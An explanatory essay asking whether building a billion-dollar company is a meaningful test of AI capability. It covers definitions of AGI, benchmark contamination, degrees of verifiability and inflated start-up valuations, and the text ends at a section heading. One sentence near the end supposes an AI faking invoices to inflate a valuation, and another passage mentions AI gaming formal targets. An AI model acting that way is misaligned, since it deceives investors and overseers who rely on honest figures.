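# Is Building a Billion-Dollar Company a Meaningful Test of AI Capability?

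## What is the billion-dollar company test?

The billion-dollar company test is a proposed test of whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can start, grow and run a technology company that becomes worth more than a billion dollars. People usually bring it up in arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that loosely means AI as capable as a human being. Researchers have never agreed on a definition of AGI. Most of the proposed definitions rely on exams, puzzles or comparisons with human test-takers, while the company test relies on customers and investors.

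The best-known version of the test comes from a March 2026 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, in which Fridman interviewed Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to the podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Fridman defined AGI as an AI that could do Huang's job, a definition he called perhaps ridiculous. Huang asked whether the company had to be a good one. Fridman replied only that it had to be worth more than a billion dollars, and said the AI would have to invent something, find customers, sell to them, manage, and build a team of "some agents, some humans". He asked whether this was five, ten, fifteen or twenty years away. Huang replied, "I think it's now," and added, "I think we've achieved AGI."

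The agents in that list are AI agents. An agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment account, so that it can take a step, look at what happened and choose the next step. Huang and Fridman had in mind the sort that people run with OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. (The official transcript has "Open-Claude"; Lockwood, in *From Jensen Huang*, transcribes the same words as "OpenClaw", which fits the conversation better.)

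Huang narrowed his answer when Fridman pressed him on whether an AI could really run such a company. "Possible," he said, because "you said a billion, and you didn't say forever." He imagined an agent building a small app that a few billion people each pay 50 cents to use, after which the business folds. Two billion people paying 50 cents each would produce a billion dollars in sales, but Fridman had asked about the company's value. Huang then qualified his answer again. He would not be surprised by a sudden hit, perhaps a digital influencer, that people use for a couple of months and then drop, but he said "the odds of 100,000 of those agents building NVIDIA is zero percent."

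The claim behind the headlines is that an agent might, with today's technology, produce a short-lived commercial success. Fridman's definition started with an AI that could do Huang's job, and Huang answered no to that part.

Kahn (2026) reported the following week, in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, that few AI researchers accept the definition. It is more specific than the usual ones because it names a sum, but narrower because building a business may not require every human cognitive skill. The alternatives Kahn describes look more like psychological tests. A Google DeepMind team proposed testing AI on ten faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition, and comparing the results with those of a representative sample of adults. A team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety also used ten domains, and gave GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in August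 2025, a score of 57%.

### Earlier tests with money in them

Before Fridman, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had also proposed using a business to test AI. He called his 2023 proposal the Modern Turing Test. In the original Turing test, from 1950, a judge chats by text with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Suleyman thought language models had nearly passed it and that their success had taught us little. Fortune (2023) reported his complaint that the original test reveals nothing about whether a system can plan over long periods.

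In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Suleyman (2023) proposed replacing the Turing test with one in which a person gives an AI $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The AI would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers and shippers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. Humans could approve certain steps, open the bank account and sign documents. Suleyman said he wanted to learn what the machine could do, not whether it was intelligent "as such". He coined the term "artificial capable intelligence" for systems that would pass, which he placed short of AGI, and guessed that such a system could be as little as two years away.

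The two proposals differ in how much they specify, as well as in their target amounts. Suleyman specified a starting sum, a rough deadline and a type of business, which is most of what a second team would need to repeat the test. He didn't say whether the million is revenue or profit, which matters a great deal on a retail platform. Fridman specified only the target. His version has no budget or time limit, and it lets the AI hire humans without clearly limiting how much of the work they do.

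A third, far larger figure, about $100 billion in profits, comes from an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, under terms that gave it commercial rights to OpenAI's technology only until AGI was achieved. The companies therefore needed a way to decide when that had happened, but the definition in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", is hard to enforce. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) recounts that in December 2024 The Information reported on an undisclosed 2023 agreement between them. It defined AGI as achieved only once OpenAI had built systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, which is where the $100 billion figure comes from.

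That wording required only that systems be able to generate the profits, so the parties could still have disagreed over a forecast. The figure came from what OpenAI owed its investors, not from a theory of intelligence. OpenAI was also a long way from reaching it. Kahn gives its reported revenue for 2025 as $13 billion, with $8 billion of cash burned.

The public terms of the arrangement later moved away from the profit figure. OpenAI alone had held the power to decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025), but in October 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any such declaration. The companies amended the deal again on April 27, 2026. OpenAI's revenue-share payments now run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", in Microsoft's words, and Microsoft's licence runs through 2032. Willison takes this to be the end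 of the AGI clause, and it is hard to read it otherwise. Microsoft's stated reasons were simplicity and predictability. The companies may have had other reasons, but with billions of dollars at stake, they chose fixed dates over any financial or expert test of AGI.

### The test comes back in September 2026

On September 6, 2026, Huang again declared that AGI had arrived, in a post on X about OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. He mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips OpenAI had used to train it but not a billion-dollar company. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, noted the omission and asked Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, whether Astra could build such a company. Luria said it theoretically could, but that "it's a hypothetical" until one person with an AI model, or an agent alone, has built a billion-dollar business.

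(Roytburg credits the definition to Huang, as other press accounts did. The transcript shows that Fridman supplied it and Huang accepted it.)

Others doubted that Huang was an impartial judge. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies' claims, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to announce AGI. He plainly does, and TechSpot made the same complaint in an article titled *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Huang has also been inconsistent about the milestone. TechSpot notes that on an earnings call in August he had called it senseless, on the grounds that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks.

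The economist Basil Halperin of the University of Virginia told Roytburg that the models are astounding, but that by the standard of a well-educated adult "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He had asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It did the job, but he had to supervise it for three hours. Halperin's own market test looks at the whole economy instead of one firm. If investors expected AI to speed up growth, real interest rates should rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth, and he sees no rise on that scale.

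### Why people want a test like this

Much of the test's appeal comes from problems with benchmarks, the usual way of measuring AI. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard programming benchmark, has 500 problems from real open-source software projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the unrepaired code, then tries to fix it. It succeeds if the revised code passes a set of software tests that the model has not seen.

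The projects and their repairs are public, though. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that every leading model the company examined could reproduce, for some tasks, either the original human repair or the exact wording of the problem. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's identification number. OpenAI also had engineers audit 138 problems that one of its models often failed. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, and many of those faults would cause a correct repair to fail. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, but in a later audit it estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken.

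A model can't pass the billion-dollar company test by memorising the answer, because there is no set answer that could leak into its training data. The model may have been trained on the history of every successful start-up, but most of the opportunities those companies found are gone, and its competitors know the same history.

Building a company also requires many abilities at once. It is a long-horizon task, meaning that success depends on many linked decisions over days, months or years. An agent could write excellent code and still fail because it priced the product badly in the second month or forgot what it had promised a supplier. Benchmarks tend to test such abilities separately, in tasks short enough to score. Halperin's playlists are a small example of what this leaves out, because the model could do each step but still needed a person watching.

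Voters, journalists and sceptical investors cannot judge a repair to a Python library and have to take the laboratory's word for the score, but anyone can understand that a business exists and that people pay for what it sells. Customers also have no stake in making the model look good. People with different opinions can therefore check the result and agree on it, though how firmly they can agree varies.

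### Measuring with an outcome and training on it

People can use an outcome like this to measure an existing AI, or developers can use it as a score from which an AI learns. People arguing about the company test often switch between these two uses.

Models learn through reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers call the score a verifiable reward when it comes from an objective check, such as a software test, rather than someone's opinion. Programming suits this method very well. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in a passage quoted by Willison (2025) that the practice environment has to be resettable, so that a new attempt can begin; efficient, so that the model can make many attempts; and rewardable. Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification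 and verifier's law* that most proposed benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have so far solved them, which is probably not a coincidence.

Suleyman's version of the test, with its $100,000 stake and few months of trading, is practical for measuring a model but much less practical for training one. A single measurement costs $100,000, which is trivial next to what laboratories spend on a model. Training on a thousand attempts would take $100 million in stakes alone. The thousand shops would also compete for some of the same customers, which would distort the results, and the developer could not reset the market for another round. For a programming task, the developer can copy the same software project a thousand times and get the scores quickly.

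In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asks how anyone would train an AI to build a business. This is hard because the attempt has to take place in the real world, the result may take months or years, and nobody can replay the attempt with small changes to learn which decision made the difference.

The gap between training and measurement is wider for Fridman's version. Developers can't train a model directly on building billion-dollar companies, but no laboratory needs to set up the measurement. Entrepreneurs are already giving agents money and work for their own reasons, and if one of those ventures reaches a billion dollars, the public will hear about it. The time and expense involved also protect the measurement in one respect. SWE-bench Verified became unreliable because its answers got into training data, but a developer can't repeatedly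 train a model on an outcome that takes years to arrive. However, the same time and expense mean that observers will have very few results, perhaps only one, and no record of how many agents tried and failed.

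## Is verifiability a yes-or-no property?

Anyone can check whether a company is worth a billion dollars, and people who like the company test tend to stop there. But "can anyone check it?" bundles together at least six questions:

- Do people agree on what counts as success?
- How long do they have to wait for the result?
- What does finding out cost in money, labour and risk?
- How noisy is the result? In other words, how often does a bad attempt succeed, or a good one fail, by luck?
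- Does a near miss earn partial credit?
- Can someone restore the starting situation and try again?

A times-table quiz does well on all six. A start-up does well on the first, passably on the fifth (a company worth $300 million has clearly achieved something), and badly on the other four.

### Checking an answer and making an attempt

The best-known list of conditions for easy checking comes from Jason Wei, a researcher who worked on reasoning models at OpenAI and later joined Meta. He starts from the "asymmetry of verification", his term for the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve but a minute to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as computing it, because the checker more or less has to redo the addition. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli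 in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years.

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training an AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He breaks "verifiable" into five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
2. A check takes no more than a few seconds.
3. The checker can handle many solutions at the same time.
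4. The result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely, with little noise.
5. The check can rank solutions from worse to better, instead of only passing or failing them.

"Proportional" suggests more precision than Wei supplies, since he gives no unit for verifiability. He clearly has a scale in mind, though, and a task can rate high on one condition and low on another. Wei notes that nearly all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions but not the fifth, because each answer is simply right or wrong. The usual fix is to average the answers into a graded score, so a model that solves 350 of 500 programming problems scores 70%. Averaging requires many results, so it can't be used on a single company, which provides only one.

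People can also make checking easier by doing some of the work beforehand. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a good set of test cases for a program. Once somebody has written the key or the tests, each check takes almost no effort. Preparation doesn't help much with the diet, because people still have to wait ten years to see the effect on health, unless they agree to accept an earlier sign, such as blood pressure, instead.

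All five conditions are about checking a solution that somebody already has. They are awkward to apply to a company because it isn't obvious what the solution is. If it is the finished company, checking it takes minutes, since that only requires looking up the price investors paid in the last funding round. If it is the plan, or the decision in the second month to halve the product's price, it resembles the bison diet, which is quick to propose and slow to judge. Either way, somebody has to run the business for years before there is anything to look up, and none of Wei's conditions accounts for those years.

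In the passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Andrej Karpathy asks to what extent an AI can "practice" a task. Two of his three conditions, "resettable" and "efficient", concern the attempt. The third, "rewardable", concerns the check, and he wants an automated process to supply the reward. A violinist who could give only one concert every seven years would not improve quickly, even if she could hear instantly whether it had gone well.

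### Why buying things online turned out to be hard

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson* (June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel builds an argument on the same distinction while interviewing Sanderson, who runs the mathematics video channel 3Blue1Brown. Patel grants that AI has moved fast in mathematics partly because the answers are verifiable. He then asks why progress has been so slow in computer use, which means operating websites and programs as a person does, by looking at the screen and clicking. Computer use is verifiable too, since someone can check whether a parcel from Etsy is on its way or an event is booked.

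Patel answers that computer use lacks "grindability", his term for being able to restore the same starting situation and run a task over and over. Present training methods need a great many attempts because models learn little from each one. But websites such as Amazon have software that detects and blocks bots, so a developer can't send a thousand agents through the same checkout at once. Running that many agents in parallel also takes a lot of computing power. A developer can train agents on a copy of a website instead, but building a copy of every website that matters is slow and labour-intensive.

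Programming has none of these troubles, because a developer can copy a software project as often as needed. Patel stresses what identical copies do for credit assignment, the job of working out which of many decisions caused the final result. If all the attempts start from the same place and some succeed, the difference between the successes and the failures must lie in what the model did. (He makes this sound a little easier than it is. Two long attempts can differ in hundreds of decisions, and the developer still needs many attempts to see which differences mattered. But at least nobody has to wonder whether the world changed in between.)

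He then extends the argument to starting a business and to trading in the markets for a day. Trading is the more instructive example because its results are quick but not repeatable. A day trader has an undisputed result in dollars by evening, but can't repeat the test under the same market conditions. A business has the same problem, and its results also take longer to arrive. If one agent's shop thrives and another's fails, the cause might be pricing or the closure of a competitor.

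Patel, who works outside the AI laboratories, called his argument a "totally naive theory". The slow progress could also have other explanations. For example, models have trained on far more text and code than records of people clicking through checkouts. Even if Patel is wrong about the cause, a task can have an objective, undisputed result and still be a poor one to practise on, so a developer can't tell from verifiability alone whether training will work.

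In November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He expects AI to automate AI research, a field with plenty of quick measurements, and the improved systems to be better at everything else. His forecast doesn't depend on finding a way to rerun businesses.

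### A check that took a century

Some outcomes are much harder to verify than a business. The conversation with Sanderson contains a good example from mathematics, which is usually cited as a field where checking is easy.

Checking a proof is easy if it is written in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step and returns a yes or a no. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are spread out. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. The cut has no bearing on whether the theorem is true, but it makes the proof much quicker for a person to read. At ten seconds a line, the long version would take about 24 working years and the short one about five weeks.

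Proofs in ordinary language are harder to verify. Sanderson relays the mathematician Alex Kontorovich's worry about AI systems that produce ten papers a day. Even if 99 in 100 were correct, readers would not know which one was wrong, so they would have to check every paper in full, and finding an error in a long proof is miserable work.

But mathematicians value new concepts as well as correctness. Patel's example is group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, which grew out of an old puzzle about solving equations. Schoolchildren learn a formula for equations with an x² in them, and Italian mathematicians of the Renaissance found formulas for x³ and x⁴. The puzzle was whether there is also one for x⁵.

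Around 1770, Joseph-Louis Lagrange studied the problem of solving x⁵ equations by asking what happens to an expression when its letters trade places. The sum a + b + c + d never changes, while the product (a + b)(c + d) takes only three values, however the four letters are shuffled. Lagrange saw that this is what allows a solver to reduce an x⁴ equation to an x³ one. To do the same for x⁵, he needed a suitable expression in five letters that took four values or fewer across all 120 arrangements. His approach was the right one, but he couldn't find such an expression, and the problem remained unsolved.

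About fifty years later, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula exists for equations with an x⁵ term. Évariste Galois, a French teenager, then worked on a broader theory of the symmetries that determine which particular equations have solutions of this kind. The academy in Paris rejected his papers, and he died after a duel in 1832, aged twenty. According to Sanderson, roughly twenty more years passed before Joseph Liouville found something in the notes and cleaned them up, and about another twenty before Camille Jordan produced something like modern group theory. Later, in twentieth-century physics, Murray Gell-Mann used groups to anticipate the existence of quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons. Patel calls this a "hundred-year verification loop".

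An automatic scorer that rewarded solved problems would have given Abel full marks and Lagrange nothing. It might not have given Galois much either, since Abel had already settled the famous question. Galois's human reviewers did no better, though Sanderson acknowledges that the papers were incomplete and hard to follow. They may have judged the manuscript correctly but missed the value of its idea.

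Galois may not be a representative example, because people remember rejected manuscripts only when the ideas in them turn out to be good. Sanderson himself offers general relativity as a contrary case, saying that people could tell right away it was a good theory. So a new concept doesn't always need a century to be recognised as good, but nobody knows beforehand how long it will take.

### Six outcomes compared

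The table puts six outcomes against the six questions. The entries are rough, and a specialist could quarrel with several of them.

| Outcome | Agreed answer? | Wait for the result | Cost of finding out | Noise | Partial credit | Repeatable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Yes | Seconds, longer for huge proofs | Computing time | Almost none | Little, apart from useful steps | Yes, without limit |
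| Software feature | Mostly | Seconds to minutes | Low, once someone has written tests | Low if the tests are good | Share of tests passed | Yes, from a copy of the project |
| Online purchase | Yes | Minutes for the order, days for the parcel | Price of the item, or the work of copying the website | Low | Steps completed | Badly on a live site, well on a copy |
| Drug trial | Yes, if researchers fix the measure in advance | Years | Often tens of millions of dollars, plus risk to patients | High for one patient, much lower across thousands | Size of the effect | Yes, at full price each time |
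| Billion-dollar company | On the figure, yes | Usually years | Capital, labour and the risk of losing both | High | Revenue, smaller valuations | No |
| New mathematical concept | Only in hindsight | Unknown, up to a century | Little money, much expert attention | High | No accepted scale | No |

The drug trial and the company make the most useful pair to compare. Both take years and cost a fortune, but a slow, expensive check can still be excellent if it includes enough repetition. Regulators and doctors can rely on drug trials because researchers give the drug to many patients at once and a placebo to many others, which reduces noise and shows what would have happened without the drug. Nobody can found the same company a thousand times in the same year, with AI running half of the copies and people running the other half.

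### Putting a price on checking

If verifiability comes in degrees, there should be some point at which a check becomes too expensive to carry out. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) offer an economic way to look for that point in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. For every task in the economy, they compare the cost of having an AI do it with the cost of having a human verify the result.

In their model, the cost to automate a task falls as computing power and knowledge grow, and rises with the complexity of the task. The cost to verify it works differently:

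cost to verify = w × t ÷ S

Here t is the feedback delay, the time until the true result is known. S is the verifier's stock of experience, and w is what the verifier's time is worth. The delay runs from milliseconds for a compiler checking code for errors to years for a venture capital investment. With w and S fixed, a task with a five-year delay costs about 1,800 times as much to verify as one with a one-day delay. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee how something will turn out, but experts also charge more. A verifier with ten times the experience at twenty times the price would double the cost, a problem the economists call "verification cost disease".

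Catalini and colleagues multiply the verifier's wage by the years of waiting, even though the verifier spends most of those years doing something else, because they argue that the verifier is liable the whole time. A venture capitalist who approves an investment remains responsible for it until the company succeeds or fails, even if reading the accounts takes only an afternoon a year.

The model also has a verification budget, B, the most that anyone would pay to check a given task. A task that costs more than B to verify is "economically unverifiable", however objective its result would have been. Combining the costs of automation and verification gives four zones. Agents can safely do tasks that are cheap to automate and affordable to verify. Tasks that are hard to automate but affordable to verify remain with skilled people. A third group is both hard to automate and too expensive to verify.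 The economists worry about the fourth zone, where tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, because firms there will be tempted to use agents and skip the checking.

For now, building a company is probably one of the tasks that are neither. The economists give business strategy as an example of a highly complex task, and its feedback is slow. If agents become cheap and good enough to run a business plausibly, the task will move into the worrying zone, where thousands of agents run companies and nobody knows for years which agents run them well.

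The formula is an assumption about how costs behave, not a measurement, and it fits some people better than others. It fits an investor, who has money at risk. It doesn't fit a newspaper reader who wants to know whether an AI has built a billion-dollar company, because the reader loses nothing by waiting ten years. It fits a developer worst because it understates the developer's problem, since training requires the result thousands of times.

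### Where "costly" becomes "not in practice"

The idea of a budget still gives a workable answer. A result stops being checkable in practice when checking it costs more than the answer is worth to whoever pays. So the same company can be checkable for one purpose but not another, and people arguing about whether company-building "is verifiable" won't settle the question until they say what they want the result for.

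Delay alone can make a task hard to verify. *Asymmetry of Verification*, an essay by the venture capital firm Founder Collective, describes some tasks as verifiable "eventually" and gives venture investing as an example. If a correct investment is one that returns a hundred times the money, the investor has to wait ten years or more to learn whether it was correct. The essay attributes the poor record of most venture capitalists to this delay, which leaves them with too little feedback to learn from. It predicts that AI will be bad at such tasks for a long time. That prediction is an opinion, and it assumes that AI has to learn each slow task from that task's own results. But the observation about investors is a fair warning that results can arrive too late to teach anyone much.

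Lateness is a more basic problem for a measurement of AI, because laboratories now replace their leading models every few months. A verdict in 2033 on what a 2026 model could do would come long after that model had been replaced, so it would be mainly of historical interest.

Whether a check is merely expensive or impractical also changes over time. Proving that a program is correct has traditionally taken specialists, and few companies did it. Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* describes how AI and Lean are now helping to automate that work. A check that was too expensive in 2020 may be routine in 2027. In an interview with Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Christian Catalini warns against letting one AI check another on everything, because two systems that share the same assumptions can make the same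 mistakes, and the second one's approval then creates false confidence. Lean avoids this problem because its checker applies fixed rules, but no comparable checker exists for a business plan.

### Questions that money can't settle

Some outcomes are hard to verify because people don't agree on what they would be checking, not because checking takes too much effort. Sanderson imagines OpenAI announcing that a model had come up with a really good conjecture and that everyone thinks it's good. He concludes that the headline "just doesn't land the same way" as one about a solved problem. He expects the evidence to be a change of tone, with mathematicians starting to say that a model helped them decide what to work on. An editor may likewise know a good essay on sight, but as Catalini and colleagues point out, recognising quality is different from being able to write it into a contract. The editor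 also can't judge the essays of a hundred agents working at once.

A second group of questions has a clear meaning but no available evidence. One example is whether the company would have failed if it had kept its original price. People would agree on the answer if they could see it, but they would have to rerun the same year at that price, which is impossible.

The standard response to a vague goal is to replace it with a number. In a post on X about Patel's November essay, Cindy Wu objected that most of the work lies in turning fuzzy concepts into formal targets that an AI can pursue without gaming them. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answered that AI research already has such targets. His best example was the error a model makes when it predicts text it has never seen, which the first stage of training is designed to reduce. He also suggested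 measuring how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves.

His reply is persuasive for the prediction error, because there the number is the goal. It is weaker for the other examples, and it doesn't carry over to companies. Fridman made the same kind of conversion as Wu when he answered Huang's question about a good company with a sum of money. People can agree on whether a company is worth more than a billion dollars without agreeing on whether it is good, and Huang's short-lived app could meet that threshold.

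The word "verifiable" stays useful if it is limited to outcomes for which people with different opinions can say beforehand what they will look at, when they will look, and what would count as failure. A drug trial easily meets this standard, since researchers write all of it down before the first patient takes the drug. Group theory in 1832 falls far short, because nobody then could have named predicting quarks as a test. It would count as verifiable only if the word covered everything people might someday agree on, which is too broad to be useful.

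By that standard Fridman's test is only half verifiable. People could one day agree that an AI had passed, but because the test has no deadline, they could never agree that one had failed. An agent whose company is worth $40 million after six years, or even twelve, could still pass later. Even if the company closed, its owner could start another. Suleyman's version avoids this problem by limiting trading to a few months.

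## What does a billion-dollar valuation show about the AI behind it?

When newspapers report that a start-up is worth $1 billion, an investor has usually bought a small part of the company, and the $1 billion is the price of that part scaled up to the whole company.

Suppose a company has 900 million shares and sells 100 million new ones to a venture capital firm at $1 each. The firm pays $100 million for 10% of the company, which now has a billion shares. The company's post-money valuation is $1 billion, which is the price per share in the latest funding round multiplied by the total number of shares. "Post-money" means that the figure includes the $100 million just invested. The founders, employees and earlier investors sold nothing, so nobody has tested what price the other 90% would sell for.

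The same multiplication works well for most companies on the stock market, whose shares are identical and trade every day. A start-up's shares usually differ from one another, and the newest ones tend to be the most valuable.

### Why the figure tends to be too high

Venture capital firms usually buy preferred shares, which they can swap for ordinary (common) shares if the company does well. If it does badly, they generally get their money back before the common shareholders receive anything. Suppose a larger company buys the start-up in the example for only $500 million. The venture firm's tenth would be worth $50 million, but it can take its $100 million back instead. The other 900 million shares then divide $400 million, about 44 cents each. The firm paid $1 per share partly for this protection, but the post-money formula also values the shares without it at $1.

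Gornall and Strebulaev (2017), in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, worked out how much this matters. They assume that the new investor paid a fair price for the whole package, and ask what the company would have to be worth for that to be true. In their model the company's value rises and falls at random, with the large swings typical of start-ups, until a sale, a stock-market listing or a liquidation. For each possible ending, the contract determines what the new investor receives. The fair value is the X that satisfies:

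price paid = average payout to the new investor, in today's money, if the company is worth X now

Their baseline case is almost the company described above, with an earlier $50 million round added. Its fair value is $771 million, so the billion-dollar figure is 30% too high. If the contract promises the new investor double its money back in a sale, the overstatement rises to 94%, which puts the fair value near $515 million. Part of the baseline overstatement comes from the formula counting shares set aside for future employees, which nobody owns yet, rather than from insurance. Without those shares, the 30% falls to 23%.

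The overstatement also depends on the size of the investment. At a billion-dollar valuation, it is 44% when an investor puts in $10 million but only 14% when an investor puts in $400 million, because the larger investor has priced a large part of the company.

To apply the model to real companies, Gornall and Strebulaev collected the legal charters of 135 American start-ups with reported valuations above $1 billion and extracted the terms with help from lawyers and law students. In the published version of the study (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020), they found that the valuations averaged 48% above fair value and that 14 companies were overvalued by more than 100%. At fair value, 65 of the 135 were worth less than $1 billion. About 30% of the companies had promised to pay their latest investors before all other shareholders, and 15% had guaranteed those investors a return if the company went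 public.

A valuation can even rise while a company is losing value. SpaceX raised money in August 2008, after several failed launches, and reported a valuation 36% higher than before. But it had promised the new investors twice their money back, and its fair value had fallen by 67% by the model's estimate. The payments company Square provides a partial check on the model. Its October 2014 round implied a valuation of $6 billion, while the model's estimate was $2.2 billion. When Square listed thirteen months later, the offer price valued it at $2.66 billion, excluding the money raised in the offering. This supports the model, but Square is only one company and its value could have changed a lot in thirteen months.

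Gornall and Strebulaev calculate "fair value" by taking the last investor's price as correct and removing only the distortion from the share terms. If that investor overpaid, their fair value is too high as well. Their data also stop in early 2017, so the 48% may not hold for start-ups in 2026.

Founders have since found another way to raise their companies' headline valuations. Foley & Lardner's *The Art of the Two-Step*, by a lawyer who works on such deals, describes start-ups that sell shares to a lead investor at one valuation and then sell more at a much higher one, often within weeks. The start-up Serval announced a valuation above $1 billion days after an earlier round, a jump of $600 million in less than a week, according to The Currency's *The fundraising tactic AI startups are using to juice valuations*. A hypothetical company could raise $50 million at a $400 million valuation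 and $10 million at a $1 billion valuation, then call itself a billion-dollar company, though five-sixths of the money came in at the lower valuation. Marina Temkin, in StrictlyVC's *Anthropic has more than doubled its ARR in the last 3 months*, says founders and investors use such methods to "manufacture a perception of market dominance".

### Better numbers to check

A sale of the whole company is stronger evidence, because a buyer has to pay for all of it. But a buyer may pay for something that only that buyer can use. In June 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy the AI coding tool Cursor for $60 billion in its own shares. *Q2 2026 Global Unicorn Tracker* (Granda, Rolfes and Wilkins, 2026) reports that Cursor was valued at $36.3 billion that same day on the secondary market, in which existing shareholders sell private shares to one another. By the end of the month the secondary figure had fallen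 to $32.8 billion, and nobody had recorded a trade since April. Both the sale price and the secondary figure are far above a billion dollars, but for a company nearer that threshold, a gap that size would decide whether it passed the test.

Stock-market prices are more current, and many people help set them, but they also fluctuate. The chipmaker Cerebras listed in May 2026 at $185 a share and closed its first day at $311.07, but by late July it was only slightly above $185 again. Some of the movement in any share price has nothing to do with the company. Halperin, the economist who looks for signs of AGI in interest rates, told Roytburg that stocks "reflect many different things". He would expect real AGI to raise interest rates, which could even make Nvidia's shares fall, because higher rates make distant profits worth less today.

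Private valuations have the opposite problem, since they can stay unchanged for years. Granda and colleagues counted 1,743 private companies worldwide with valuations above $1 billion at the end of June 2026. Of these, 47.6% had not raised money for more than two years, so their valuations were at least that old. A company drops off the list as a failure only when it raises money at a lower valuation. A struggling company that can't raise money at all may stay on the list for a long time. It could still pass Huang's version of the test, which doesn't require the company to last.

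Revenue is closer to what people want to know, because customers have paid the money. An accountant can check it against invoices and bank records without guessing about the future. But a company can buy revenue by selling a dollar's worth of goods for 80 cents, and a middleman's revenue may include a lot of money that goes straight to suppliers. Measuring profit avoids both problems, but a company spending heavily on growth can be valuable and make no profit for years.

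A year of audited profit, after paying for all the human help and computing, would be better evidence of an AI's capability than a private funding round. It would also be a harder test than Fridman's, because a company earning $50 million a year might well be worth a billion dollars, but plenty of billion-dollar companies make no profit.

### Worth billions before selling anything

Flapping Airplanes, an AI research laboratory founded in San Francisco in late 2025, has no product and no revenue. In October 2026 it raised $1 billion at a valuation of $6 billion, up from $1.5 billion in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026). It has a couple of dozen employees, and its founders hope to train AI on much less data. Investors are paying for the chance that this works, and $6 billion may turn out to be a low price if it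 does. But the valuation isn't evidence of work already done for customers.

The company is not an isolated case. Safe Superintelligence, the laboratory co-founded by Ilya Sutskever, reportedly reached a $32 billion valuation without releasing a product. Investors valued Thinking Machines Lab at $12 billion in its first funding round, before it began selling anything. By September 2026, its annualized revenue reportedly exceeded $100 million.

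A sharp rise in valuation is easier to defend when the company has customers. Blacksmith, which runs automated tests on new code, went from $550 million to $1 billion in about two months. Nolan (2026), in *AI code-testing startup Blacksmith hits $1 billion valuation as AI-written code surges*, reports that its customers had doubled to more than 10,000 since August, and that its chief executive said annual revenue was 17 times the level at the start of the year. That revenue was still only in the tens of millions of dollars, so most of the valuation was a bet on further growth, in a market that the large AI companies may enter. At the extreme, Granda and colleagues found that Hark's latest funding round valued the company at 151 times its previous valuation.

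An AI that started a company could therefore reach Fridman's billion-dollar figure within days by persuading a few investors that it would do great things. They might invest partly because an AI founder would be a novelty. Fridman also asked for an invention, customers and sales, but people who quote his test usually remember only the billion-dollar figure.

Investors can also be wrong because someone has lied to them. HeadSpin, a Silicon Valley company that sold tools for testing mobile apps, reached a valuation of $1.1 billion in 2020. In 2021 the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused its former chief executive, Manish Lachwani, of achieving that valuation with inflated sales figures and doctored invoices. After an internal investigation, the board cut the valuation to $300 million. Lachwani pleaded guilty to fraud, and in 2024 a federal judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.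 HeadSpin would have passed any test based only on valuation until the board investigated, and an AI can fake an invoice at least as easily as a person can.

### How much of the credit belongs to the AI?

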